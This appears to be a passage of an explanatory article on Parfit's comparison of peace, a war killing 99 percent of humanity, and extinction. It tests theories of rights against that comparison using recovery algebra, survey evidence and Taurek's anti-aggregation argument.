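# Parfit's comparison of peace, 99 percent death and total extinction as a test for rights theories

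## What did Parfit compare, and why is it a test for theories of rights?

Parfit's comparison of peace, near-extinction and extinction is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about how bad the end of humanity would be. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, put it on the closing pages of a long book about rationality, personal identity and future generations. There, in section 154, he set three outcomes side by side:

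1. "Peace."
2. "A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population."
3. Another nuclear war, one "that kills 100%".

Parfit claimed that a war that kills 99 percent of people would be worse than peace, that a war that kills everyone would be worse still, and that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the smaller war. He expected most people to disagree with the last claim. He reasoned that civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion more, so extinction would cut off nearly all of human history.

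The two differences need names. The *first step* is the difference in badness between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of people. The *second step* is the difference in badness between a war that kills 99 percent and one that kills everyone. With a round world population of 8 billion, the outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | People the war kills | Survivors | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
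| Peace | 0 | 8 billion | Yes |
| War that kills 99 percent | 7.92 billion | 80 million | Yes, if the survivors recover |
| War that kills everyone | 8 billion | 0 | None |

The word "existing" in Parfit's second outcome shows that his percentages refer only to people already alive. He mentions people who might have been born later only when he explains his ranking.

Parfit's claims about the order of the outcomes are much easier to accept than his claim about the size of the differences between them. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025), the philosopher Melinda Roberts writes that a few theorists think human extinction would be good, other things being equal, and many more think it would be bad. She holds that, within certain restrictions, it would be neither. But even someone who shares her view can agree that Parfit's third outcome is worse than his second, because another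 80 million people die in it and so other things are not equal.

Ranking the three outcomes also doesn't settle how large the differences between them are. Suppose their badness scores are 0, 10 and 11. The first step is then ten times the second. If the scores are 0, 10 and 1,000, the order is the same, but the second step is 99 times the first. A theory that can only rank outcomes therefore can't support or challenge the claim Parfit cared about most, that the second step is larger.

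Parfit wrote at a time of acute worry about nuclear weapons. In 1982 Jonathan Schell argued in *The New Yorker* that a nuclear war might destroy the ozone layer and make human life on Earth impossible. A year later Carl Sagan and four colleagues proposed that firestorms could darken the upper atmosphere for years and cause universal famine. According to a review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in *The New York Review of Books*, Schell and Sagan had already made the philosophical point that such a war would kill the living and also deprive innumerable generations of the chance to exist. Their physical forecasts look less reliable now. The same review reports that Ord thinks nuclear winter is unlikely to cause extinction and puts the existential risk from nuclear war at one in a thousand over the next century. These doubts don't affect Parfit's comparison, which concerns how bad the outcomes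 would be, not how likely they are.

### Bad outcomes and wrong acts

A few pages before the comparison, Parfit described ethics as covering two questions: how good or bad an outcome is, and whether an act is right or wrong. These questions are separate. A landslide that buries a village is a bad outcome even though nobody has acted wrongly, and someone who drives home drunk has acted wrongly even if they hit no one.

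In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagined that everyone chooses a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends when they die. He asked separately whether that would be bad and whether these people would have acted wrongly, and he matched each question with a principle that some people find attractive. The first is that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one, and the second is that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one.

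Parfit rejected both principles, but he describes the philosopher David Boonin as rejecting only one. Boonin agrees that some policies would make things go much worse even though they are worse for no one, but he denies that people who choose them act wrongly. He compares this choice to not making a small donation that would save a distant child's life. He thinks most people would say that giving the money is better but that keeping it is not wrong.

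All three claims in section 154 are about outcomes. Parfit did not mention rights, or say who starts the war, whether anyone attacked first, or what anyone involved owed to anyone else. He came closest to discussing rights when he used the word "crime", reporting that utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness they contain, would follow the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick and call the destruction of mankind the greatest of all conceivable crimes. But he located the badness of this crime in the happiness that would be lost, and did not discuss what the killers do to their victims.

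Parfit did discuss rights elsewhere in the book. Section 124, "Why an Appeal to Rights Cannot Solve the Problem", is about the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying whom an act wrongs when the people it seems to harm would not have existed without it. This is a different puzzle from the one about the two wars.

So anyone who uses the three outcomes to test theories of rights is adding something to Parfit's text. This is easy to miss because retellings change his wording. The New York Review of Books rephrases his question as one about "moral differences" and describes killing off the last one percent, which is an act rather than an outcome. Other writers have used the comparison to argue about outcomes, as Parfit did. Matthew Rendall, for instance, begins with it in a paper defending an impersonal theory of population ethics, meaning one that can rank outcomes regardless of whether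 they are better or worse for particular people.

### What a right is

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined a right as a claim "to something and against someone". A right therefore has a holder and at least one duty-bearer, against whom the holder has the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), following the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, states that person A has a claim that person B do something exactly when B has a duty *to A* to do it. For example, an employee has a claim to her wages, and her employer has a duty to her to pay them. Some claims hold against everyone and don't depend on a contract. A child has a claim not to be abused, and every other person has a duty to that child not to abuse them.

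People also use "right" for things that are not claims, such as the liberty to pick up a shell on a beach, which is only the absence of a duty to leave it there. The right not to be killed is a claim. Feinberg observed in a separate lecture, *Euthanasia and the Right to Life*, that people today generally think of the right to life, which includes the right not to be killed, as a claim-right rather than a mere liberty.

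Someone violates a claim-right by failing in the duty that goes with it, so a violation requires an agent who had that duty. An asteroid that kills 99 percent of humanity violates nobody's rights, although it ends as many lives as Parfit's war. The claim must also still be in force, and holders can usually waive it. A householder who invites a neighbour in, for example, waives the claim that the neighbour stay out, so the neighbour does no wrong by entering.

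A right must also have a holder, and this condition matters most for Parfit's comparison. Feinberg separated duties *to* a being from duties merely *regarding* it. People may have a duty to preserve the Taj Mahal, but they do not owe this duty to the building, which has no interests of its own and cannot be helped or hurt. If they let it fall down, they may wrong the people who value it, but not the building itself. Feinberg concluded that the beings who can have rights are those who have, or can have, interests.

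Parfit's wars meet all these conditions with respect to the people they kill. People build and launch the weapons, so the deaths are caused by agents. Nearly all of the victims have presumably done nothing to give up their claim not to be killed. A defender of rights can therefore easily condemn either war, but has more difficulty saying how much worse one is than the other.

### The test

In its simplest form the test is a short argument:

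1. An act violates a right only if there is someone who holds that right.
2. The people whom extinction prevents from ever existing never become holders of rights.
3. So their absence violates no one's rights.
4. If a catastrophe is bad only because of the rights it violates, their absence adds nothing to how bad it is.
5. Parfit thought that the loss of humanity's future was by far the larger part of what is bad about extinction.

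Anyone who accepts the first four lines must either deny that this loss makes extinction worse or explain why it does without appealing to rights.

Feinberg had considered the third outcome, total extinction, ten years before Parfit's book. He imagined that all human beings freely agree never to have children again, perhaps because the whole world converts to an ascetic religion that demands sexual abstinence. Within a few decades the species ends. Everyone alive consented, and Feinberg argued that no one can complain on behalf of the generations who would have followed, because they will never exist to be wronged. He called the result deplorable and a deeply moving tragedy, but he was inclined to conclude that it "would violate no one's rights".

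Feinberg wrote the essay to show that people who *will* live in five hundred years have rights against those who pollute the world now, but he could not find a right to come into existence. He could still call the end of humanity a tragedy because he did not think that only violations of rights can be bad. So the argument above is a problem only for a theory that uses nothing but rights, or that measures catastrophes by rights alone.

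Two of the lines are open to dispute. A rights theorist can reject the fourth by arguing that rights restrict what people may do to one another and were never meant to measure how bad outcomes are.

The second line has critics too. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) answer two arguments which assume that merely possible people cannot be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to be brought into existence. They contend that the moral theories behind those arguments do not inherently rule out such an "existential" claim. They rely on a late idea of Parfit's, that coming into existence can be good for a person without being *better* for that person than never existing. This would give possible people something at stake, but they would not necessarily have a claim that others have a duty to meet. Feinberg's essay gives some reason to doubt that they would,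 since he could find no actual interest in coming into being among people who do not yet exist.

Roberts shows how to resist Parfit's ranking while accepting, as she does, that merely possible people matter morally for their own sakes, and even that a happy person is better off existing than never existing. She defends the "loss distinction thesis", which holds that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists at some time in that outcome. Her example is a third child she could have had and did not. The child's loss in never existing does not count, but if she had had the child and a car had hit it, that loss would have counted in full. The thesis is about losses and how to rank outcomes, not about rights. If it is right, the gap that the test exposes appears in any view on which a loss must fall on somebody who exists, not only in theories of rights.

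Feinberg's childless world isolates the question of the unborn more cleanly than Parfit's wars do, because nobody in it kills anyone. For the same reason, it cannot show how the loss of the future compares with a great wrong to the living. Comparing only peace with total extinction does not separate the two, because billions of people die and the future is lost at the same time. Someone who calls extinction the worst thing that could happen might have either fact in mind.

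Parfit's middle outcome, in which 99 percent of people die, separates the number of deaths from the survival of humanity. The step from peace to this outcome kills 7.92 billion people, but humanity continues. The step from there to extinction raises the death toll by only about one percent, but no one comes afterwards. Anyone who thinks the second step is the greater one cannot be relying on the number of deaths, because the first step kills 99 times as many people. A person who measures the steps by the rights of the living will find nearly everything that matters to them in the first.

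The separation is not perfect. The second step still includes 80 million killings, an enormous atrocity on any view, so a rights theorist does not have to call the step to extinction a small matter. The comparison also depends on the 80 million survivors being able to rebuild. If they would die out within a generation or two, humanity ends in both wars, and the second step no longer contains the loss Parfit had in mind.

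## Why did Parfit think the step to extinction is much the greater?

Parfit's argument starts from the billion years or more for which he took the Earth to remain habitable, and that figure has held up well. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez, in a draft on whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, quotes Toby Ord on two climate models. One puts the heating that would end life on Earth about two billion years away, and the other sets one billion years as a lower bound. Squeeze the whole possible history of civilisation into a day, Parfit wrote, and what has happened so far takes up a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion comes to 0.43 seconds.)

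Humanity may not survive for as long as the Earth is habitable, and Parfit wrote only that the past "may be" a tiny fraction of history. But his argument does not depend on humanity lasting the full billion years. If it lasted another million, the past five thousand years would still be only half a percent of the total.

A long future also has to be worth having. Parfit thought two very different groups would accept his ranking, though they disagree about what makes the future valuable.

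### Happiness or achievement

For classical utilitarians, extinction is so great a loss because it removes the happiness of everyone who would have lived in later centuries, and this explains Sidgwick's verdict. Their reasoning depends on two assumptions that section 154 does not emphasize. The first is that future lives will contain more happiness than suffering, because otherwise a longer history would make the total worse. The second is that happiness counts even when it belongs to people who would otherwise never exist. This second assumption is part of the *total view*, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, and critics of that view reject it.

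Other writers of the time also insisted on counting later generations. In the debate about nuclear deterrence, opponents of the bomb argued that it would be better to be "red than dead". McMahan (1986) thought this comparison too narrow because it ignores people in other countries and, above all, the effects of a nuclear war on future generations.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which tries to quantify the loss if the planet were destroyed, gives two reasons for counting future lives. The first is that there is no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor, and the second is that our lives have value largely because they are part of an ongoing human history. Only the first sounds utilitarian. The second would appeal more to the other people Parfit had in mind, who see little value in the mere sum of happiness.

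These people care about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which Parfit described as a continued advance towards a wholly just worldwide community. They care most about the highest achievements of each kind and believe these would come in future centuries. Their argument does not depend on how many people will live in the future. A few thousand more years might be enough, if those years included the best that humans will ever do.

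Parfit's main example of why we might expect the best to come later was his own subject, ethics. He claimed that many people had studied ethics systematically without religious premises only since about 1960, which made it the youngest and least advanced of the sciences, and so perhaps the one with the most progress still to make. This explains why the comparison of the three outcomes appears at the end of a book on moral philosophy, in a section whose title includes the claim that the history of ethics may be just beginning. About other fields, he said only that there could be higher achievements in all the arts and sciences. Someone who suspects that the greatest music or drama already exists will think that less is lost in the second step than Parfit did.

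A defender of rights could join this group without adding up people's happiness, by valuing progress towards a world in which people respect each other's rights. But that would be a claim about what makes the future good, and it wouldn't show that extinction wrongs anyone.

The two groups agree about Parfit's wars but would disagree about others. Suppose the survivors of a war, and all their descendants, live as contented farmers for a billion years without ever regaining science. A utilitarian could think the war had spared much of the future, while someone who cares about the highest achievements would think nearly all of it was lost.

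### The missing premise

Both groups place the loss of the future in the second step, so their arguments depend on the survivors of the smaller war rebuilding. Parfit took this for granted. He wrote that the gap between the two wars may be "the difference between this tiny fraction and all of the rest of this history", which assumes that history continues after the smaller war.

A little algebra shows how much depends on this:

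- L is the loss if a war kills everyone now alive, counting only what happens to those people.
- V is the value of later generations under peace, assuming for now that humanity is then certain to survive. V is positive.
- r is the chance that the survivors of the smaller war restore a future of that value.

The people in the restored future would be different from those who would have lived if there had been peace, so the algebra already treats one set of future people as a full replacement for another. It also assumes that nothing else, such as AI systems, would carry on what humans value after extinction.

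Peace loses nothing. The smaller war loses 0.99L in deaths and, with probability 1 − r, it loses V as well. Extinction loses L + V. Subtracting each outcome from the next gives the two steps:

First step = 0.99L + (1 − r)V

Second step = 0.01L + rV

The second step is therefore greater only if (2r − 1)V is more than 0.98L. Here are some examples:

| Value of the future (V) | Chance of recovery (r) | First step | Second step |
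|---|---|---|---|
| 100L | 1 | 0.99L | 100.01L |
| 100L | 0.9 | 10.99L | 90.01L |
| 100L | 0.5 | 50.99L | 50.01L |
| 100L | 0.1 | 90.99L | 10.01L |
| 0 | Any | 0.99L | 0.01L |

The bottom row shows the view that extinction adds no loss beyond the deaths. On that view, the first step is 99 times as great as the second, whatever the survivors do. The top row is Parfit's case, in which recovery is certain.

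If r is one half or less, the second step is not greater, however valuable the future is. When r is one half, V adds the same amount to both steps, and the first step is still slightly greater. When r is below one half, a more valuable future counts against Parfit, because most of the expected loss comes with the smaller war.

This is a little surprising, because discussions of extinction tend to focus on the size of V, which can be enormous. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers the next billion years, assuming lifespans of no more than about a century and no migration to other planets. If 8 billion people are alive at any time, this comes to 80 quadrillion lives, or 10 million for each person alive today. But V stops mattering to the ranking long before it gets that large. If V equals L, r has to be above 0.99. The threshold falls to 0.549 at 10L and 0.505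 at 100L. After that, another million or billion future lives per person barely moves the threshold closer to one half.

It is harder for the second step to be *very much* greater, as Parfit claims. As V grows, the deaths of existing people make less difference to the comparison, and the second step approaches r/(1 − r) times the first. If r is 0.9, the second step can never be more than nine times the first, however many people the future holds. For it to be more than 99 times the first, r must be above 0.99. Rendall quotes an estimate that a war which kills everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than one that kills 99 percent. On the algebra above, this is possible only if the survivors have no more than about a one-in-a-million chance of failing to recover.

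Parfit's defenders have a fair answer to some of this. He was comparing outcomes, and an outcome includes whatever happens later, so they can stipulate that humanity recovers in the middle outcome. That makes r equal to 1, and the second step is then greater as long as V is more than 0.98L. Doubts about recovery therefore don't affect the ranking as a claim about value, but they do matter when someone uses it to judge a real war, whose survivors might not rebuild.

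The assumption that peace guarantees survival is also wrong, and correcting it helps Parfit. Suppose humanity has only an 80 percent chance of a full future even without a war. The smaller war can then take away at most that 80 percent chance, so for a very valuable future the break-even chance of recovery falls from 50 percent to 40 percent. The result depends on how the survivors' prospects compare with those humanity would have had without the war.

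### Would the survivors recover?

Parfit's smaller war leaves 80 million survivors. For r to be high, they must avoid dying out in the first few decades, and their descendants must then regain something like the present level of civilisation. Rodriguez has written about both stages.

In her study of the first stage, she asks whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She thinks this very unlikely after a catastrophe that kills 90 percent of people, even with severe damage to infrastructure and the climate. She still thinks it fairly unlikely after one that kills 99.99 percent and leaves 800,000 survivors. Parfit's war, which kills 99 percent, falls between these cases. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, at least a thousand times fewer than Parfit's war leaves.

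One of Rodriguez's main reasons is that survivors could live for a while on food and goods left over from before the collapse while they learned to farm or fish. The other is that survivors would be scattered. A drought that killed one group might not affect another on a different continent, so extinction would require many groups to die out separately. Rodriguez illustrates this with 8 million survivors. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000 and each group has a 99 percent chance of perishing, the chance that every group perishes is still only about 1 in 3,000. With eight groups of a million it would be 92 percent, but she finds it implausible that a group that large would be so likely to die out. The same calculation for Parfit's 80 million survivors, in 80 groups of a million, gives 45 percent.

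These calculations treat each group's fate as independent of the others, but a nuclear winter would hit many groups at once. Rodriguez acknowledges that this could make her figures too low. She also describes evidence against survival, such as the Franklin expedition, whose members slowly died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. Her research is also thin in places. She reports spending 5 to 10 hours on her section about the first years after a catastrophe, using popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and expert interviews. But her estimates could be off by a lot without changing her conclusion about 80 million survivors.

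The second stage is much less certain. Rodriguez's draft on recovery starts from a pessimistic scenario in which people have gone back to hunting and gathering. She is fairly confident farming would return, because it began independently in several regions after the last ice age. But the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song dynasty China came close to one, while others think Britain's depended on a rare mix of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

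She then asks whether people would regain industry before some natural disaster wiped them out. This table shows her estimates of the chance that they would:

| Yearly chance of natural extinction | Everything takes as long as it did the first time (about 300,000 years) | Farming returns quickly, but industry takes as long as before | Industry returns in 100 to 3,700 years | Industry returns in 1,000 to 33,000 years |
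|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 4.5% | 58% | 81–99% | 32–93% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 74% | 99% | 99.6–99.99% | 97–99.9% |

Each entry is roughly the chance that recovery comes before natural extinction, treating both as random events. If recovery takes T years on average and the yearly chance of extinction is p, this chance is about 1/(1 + pT). With T at 10,000 years and p at 1 in 14,000, it is 58 percent, as in the table. It falls below one half when the average recovery time is longer than the average wait for a natural extinction, which is 14,000 years in the top row and 870,000 years in the bottom row.

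The headline figure in Rodriguez's summary, 97 to 99.99 percent, comes from the two right-hand columns of the bottom row. Parfit's ranking would fail at 4.5 percent and at the low end of the 32 to 93 percent range. But both entries use a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who calculated it, think the true risk is almost certainly lower. The 300,000-year column also assumes that survivors gain nothing from books, scrap metal or the memory that engines are possible. Rodriguez expects these to make recovery 3 to 90 times faster.

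Her headline figure may be somewhat too high. When she published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She had also come to think permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years. The table also includes only natural causes of extinction, although people who regain industry could regain nuclear weapons too.

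*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* allows for that possibility by assuming that civilisation may have to recover several times. In its simplest model, a civilisation at a given level of technology always has the same chance of going extinct and the same chance of spreading to the stars, however many collapses came before it. If that's right, descendants who return to today's level have the same prospects as people today, including the same chance of another disaster. The r in the algebra is then just the chance that they get back to that level.

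How long they take makes almost no difference in itself. A delay of 33,000 years is about 0.003 percent of a billion.

All of this makes it more likely than not that survivors of Parfit's smaller war would recover. For anyone who values the future as he did, that supports his claim that the second step is greater, but it is less clear how much greater. Even if the survivors were certain to get through the first generation, the second step would be at most about 32 times as great as the first if they had a 97 percent chance of regaining industry, and at most about 10,000 times as great if they had a 99.99 percent chance.

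### What do most people believe?

Parfit claimed that most people think the first step is greater, but he gave no evidence for this and didn't explain why they would think so. In a talk about the psychology of existential risk, Stefan Schubert (2018) called the claim a psychological hypothesis, separate from Parfit's own ethical view. His explanation was that people focus on the individuals who suffer and die.

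Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested the hypothesis on samples of the British public, the American public and Oxford students. Their abstract gives a total of 2,507 participants, but the sample sizes reported for the separate studies add up to 2,485. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78 percent said that human extinction would be bad. All 183 participants were also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was close to neutral, at 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, which gives only weak support to this assumption that utilitarians need.

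In the main studies, participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100 percent. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent or the one between 80 and 100 percent. The researchers described participants who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad."

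Schubert and colleagues made three changes to Parfit's wording. They replaced "peace" because the word has pleasant associations, left out nuclear war because they saw no need to specify it, and lowered the deaths from 99 to 80 percent to make recovery more plausible. The lower figure should make people more likely to choose the second step even apart from recovery, because the first step now involves only four times as many deaths as the second, compared with 99 times as many in Parfit's version.

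They randomly assigned each participant to one version of the question. Apart from the basic version, there were four variants:

- Zebras: the catastrophe kills 80 or 100 percent of the world's zebras.
- Sterility: the catastrophe kills no one but leaves 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children.
- Long-term prompt: the question asks participants to remember the long-term consequences, and points out that humanity could recover from 80 percent deaths but not from extinction.
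- Very good future: humanity goes on to live for a very long time without war, crime or depression, unless everyone dies.

The students answered only the basic version and the one with a very good future. So did a further group of 71 people, whom the researchers recruited mainly through effective altruism networks and who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad:

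| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term prompt | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the basic version, Parfit's prediction held in all three samples of people he might have meant by "most people". The percentages exclude participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order, who made up 17 percent of the British group and a third of the students. With them included, 19 percent of the British participants and 24 percent of the students said that the second difference was greater.

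One of the two explanations Schubert and colleagues give for the result is that people feel strongly for the victims and so concentrate on the immediate harm. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken that feeling, and more people judged the second difference greater in them, although among Americans the effect of sterility fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The sterility version is close to Feinberg's childless world, except that nobody in it has agreed to have no children. More than half of each sample still thought the first difference greater in that version.

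Their other explanation is that people neglect the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. In both countries, the prompt about the future more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Even then, British respondents were evenly split, and a clear majority of Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad. Participants may also have inferred from the prompt which answer the researchers were looking for.

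The algebra suggests a third explanation, which the study cannot rule out. The basic version doesn't mention recovery, so someone who cares a great deal about the future but doubts that the remaining 20 percent of humanity would rebuild has good reason to choose the first step. The long-term prompt says that recovery is possible, and the version with a very good future says that it happens. Schubert and colleagues attribute the higher agreement in that last version, compared with the prompt, to the quality of the future, but some of the increase may come from removing doubt about r.

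Participants were also not asked how much greater the difference they chose was. Someone who thought the second step was slightly greater gave the same answer as someone who thought it was a million times greater, so the study did not measure how many people share Parfit's view that it is very much greater.

Participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues say that careful thought might lead more people to that view, but they call this finding only suggestive. The very high figures among people devoted to reducing existential risk are no better evidence about the effect of careful thought, since many of them had probably already met Parfit's argument and may have chosen their cause because of it.

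*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller picture of why people think extinction is bad, though its later surveys did not repeat the comparison of three outcomes. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66 and 70 percent of participants thought human extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, between 21 and 27 percent thought it would be neither good nor bad, and the rest thought it would be good. When Americans ranked eight issues for society to prioritise, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

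A belief that extinction is unlikely does not explain why people rank preventing it low. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to be 30 percent before preventing it became society's highest priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15 and 40 percent. Coleman and colleagues also tried teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size, as someone persuaded by Parfit's argument might when setting priorities. The 10 to 15 minute training had no effect on how highly people prioritised preventing extinction.

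Yet the reasons people gave are fairly close to Parfit's. They most strongly endorsed the reasons that extinction would destroy all human progress, that it would breach a duty to protect future generations, and that it would cause pain to the people who died. The first is close to the view of those who value the ideal goods. The second involves a duty to people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. The third fits the focus on victims that Schubert and colleagues describe.

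## How does counting rights violations among the living rank the three outcomes?

People who think the first step is greater seem to have the victims in mind, and a theory of rights can make that thought precise. On the *counting view*, the gravity of a catastrophe depends only on the number and weight of the rights violations against people alive at the time. To apply the view, someone identifies which rights the people responsible violate for each person alive when the catastrophe begins, gives each violation a weight and adds up the weights.

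This is the simplest theory on which a catastrophe is bad only because of the rights it violates. It deliberately leaves out any rights that later generations may have, and many defenders of rights would object to adding up violations at all.

### The basic count

If we first count only violations of the right not to be killed, and give each a weight of 1, peace scores 0, the war that kills 99 percent scores 7.92 billion, and the war that kills everyone scores 8 billion.

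| Step | Violations added | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| First step (peace to 99 percent killed) | 7.92 billion | 99% |
| Second step (99 percent killed to everyone killed) | 80 million | 1% |

Counting rights violations among the living ranks the outcomes in the same order as Parfit does, with peace best and extinction worst, but it makes the step from peace to 99 percent death 99 times as large as the step from 99 percent death to extinction. On Parfit's view, the second step is about 101 times as large as the first if the survivors are certain to recover and the future is worth 100 times what everyone now alive would lose by being killed.

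The ratio of the first step to the second is f/(1 − f), where f is the share of people who die in the smaller war. It doesn't depend on the size of the population or on how much weight a killing gets, as long as that weight is the same for everyone. With 4 billion people, for example, the steps would be 3.96 billion and 40 million. If the smaller war killed only 1 percent of people, the second step would be 99 times the first, and someone who counts violations would agree with Parfit that the step to extinction is much the greater, though for a different reason.

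Most people in the surveys by Schubert and colleagues judged the first step to be the bigger one, as the counting view implies. But this doesn't show that they were counting rights violations, because the basic version of the question didn't say what caused the catastrophe. If it was a natural disaster, it violated no rights, and all three outcomes would score 0. The majority's answer fits a count of deaths better than a count of rights violations. We can't tell the two counts apart in Parfit's example, because every death in his wars is also a killing.

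### What the count explains

The counting view easily explains why killing billions of people is an enormous wrong, without any claim about how long humanity would otherwise last, how many people would be born or whether their lives would be happy. The count does not depend on V, the value of later generations, or r, the chance that survivors rebuild.

Counting only rights violations among the living is an advantage if the future would be bad. Suppose later generations would suffer so much that the value of their lives, V, is −10L, where L is the loss to people now alive if a war kills them all. On the total view, the war causes a loss of L but prevents suffering worth 10L, so it makes the world better. Someone who counts rights violations would still count 8 billion of them.

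The total view has a similar problem even if the future would be good. Suppose V is 100L under peace, but the survivors of the smaller war build a future that is 1 percent better. The improvement adds L and the deaths subtract 0.99L, so the total view ranks the war slightly above peace. It is hard to believe that a 1 percent improvement for people born later could make up for 7.92 billion killings. On the counting view it can't, because that view doesn't count benefits to later people.

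On the counting view, the wrong consists entirely of wrongs to particular people who had claims against the killers. For a classical utilitarian, if V is 100L, about 99 percent of the loss in extinction is happiness that later generations would have had, and about 1 percent is the loss to the people who die.

### If the survivors are wronged too

The basic count treats the 80 million survivors of the smaller war as if nobody had done anything to them. In a real nuclear war many of them would be injured, ill, homeless and bereaved, and it is plausible that the people who started the war would have violated their rights too. Let k be the total weight of the violations each survivor suffers, compared with a weight of 1 for a killing. As shares of the whole population, the steps become:

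First step = 0.99 + 0.01k

Second step = 0.01(1 − k)

The second step shrinks because the people who die in it already count for something in the smaller war. Killing them raises the weight of what each of them suffers from k to 1, so it adds only the difference. For a population of 8 billion, measured in killings, the results are:

| Weight of the wrongs to each survivor (k) | First step | Second step | First step divided by second |
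|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 billion | 80 million | 99 |
| 0.1 | 7.928 billion | 72 million | 110 |
| 0.5 | 7.96 billion | 40 million | 199 |
| 0.9 | 7.992 billion | 8 million | 999 |

A fuller account of what the war does to the living therefore moves the counting view further from Parfit's ranking. If k were greater than 1, the order would change too, and the war that kills 99 percent would be worse than the war that kills everyone. The survivors would then have to suffer wrongs worse than being killed, which is hard to believe of people who mostly want to go on living. But the counting view ranks extinction as the worst outcome only if k is below 1.

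The count could go the other way if extinction involved a large enough extra wrong to its victims. People who know that nobody will outlive them might feel a despair that victims of the smaller war would not. Suppose causing this despair violates a right and adds a weight of m for each of the 8 billion victims. The second step is then 0.01(1 − k) + m, which is greater than the first only if m is more than 0.98 + 0.02k. The despair would have to weigh almost as much as being killed, and everyone would have to feel it. In a nuclear war, many people would die without knowing whether others had survived elsewhere. If only the last 80 million felt the despair, it would have to weigh more than 98 times as much as being killed for each of them.

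### What if claims may not be added?

These calculations all rely on *aggregation*, adding up different people's claims to decide which act or outcome is worse. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek argued against aggregation with an example about a scarce drug. Six people will die without the drug. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the others needs only a fifth. Many people think the drug's owner should obviously save the five. Taurek would toss a coin, so that each of the six has an equal chance of survival.

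The usual reason for saving the five is that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagined that David owned the drug and that someone tried to persuade him to give it up for this reason. David might ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and each of the others could say the same about theirs, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as David's. Similarly, many people can have mild headaches without anyone having a migraine.

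Taurek thought it made sense to add up the value of objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects and he could save either one or the other five, he would save the five. But he cared about people's losses because of what those losses meant to them, and he thought that counting five people as worth five times as much as one would be valuing them as he valued objects. He said he would toss a coin even if there were fifty people on one side. John T. Sanders extends the reasoning to ten billion people against one, where it still gives everyone a fifty-fifty chance.

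Taurek's example is about rescue, not killing. He wrote that none of the five has a claim to the drug, so David violates no one's rights by keeping it. But people do have a claim against those who would kill them in a nuclear war, so a rights theorist who applies Taurek's argument to Parfit's wars borrows only his refusal to add up losses.

A rights theorist could measure a catastrophe by the strongest complaint any one person has about it, rather than by adding up violations. Nobody has a complaint about peace. In both wars, the strongest complaint belongs to someone the war kills. The score therefore rises from 0 to 1 between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, and stays at 1 if the war kills everyone. A single murder also scores 1, so it ties with both wars.

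Taurek might not have called this a tie. He said he couldn't give a satisfactory account of what it means to call one outcome worse than another without saying for whom. If he was right to be suspicious of such judgments, Parfit's question about which difference is greater may not have an answer.

#### Breaking the tie

We can rank extinction last without adding different people's losses together. Suppose the larger war would also kill everyone who dies in the smaller one. Extinction is then no better for anybody and much worse for the other 80 million people, which answers David's question, "Worse for whom?" In a footnote, Taurek set aside choices between overlapping groups like these, such as saving A alone or saving both A and B, and admitted that it was not completely obvious how someone with his views would deal with them.

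Comparing the sizes of the steps is harder, because the 7.92 billion people who die in the first step and the 80 million who die in the second are different people. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, sets out an argument from the philosopher Frances Kamm that could help:

1. It is worse if B and C die than if B alone dies.
2. A's death is as bad as B's death.
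3. Therefore, it is worse if B and C die than if A alone dies.

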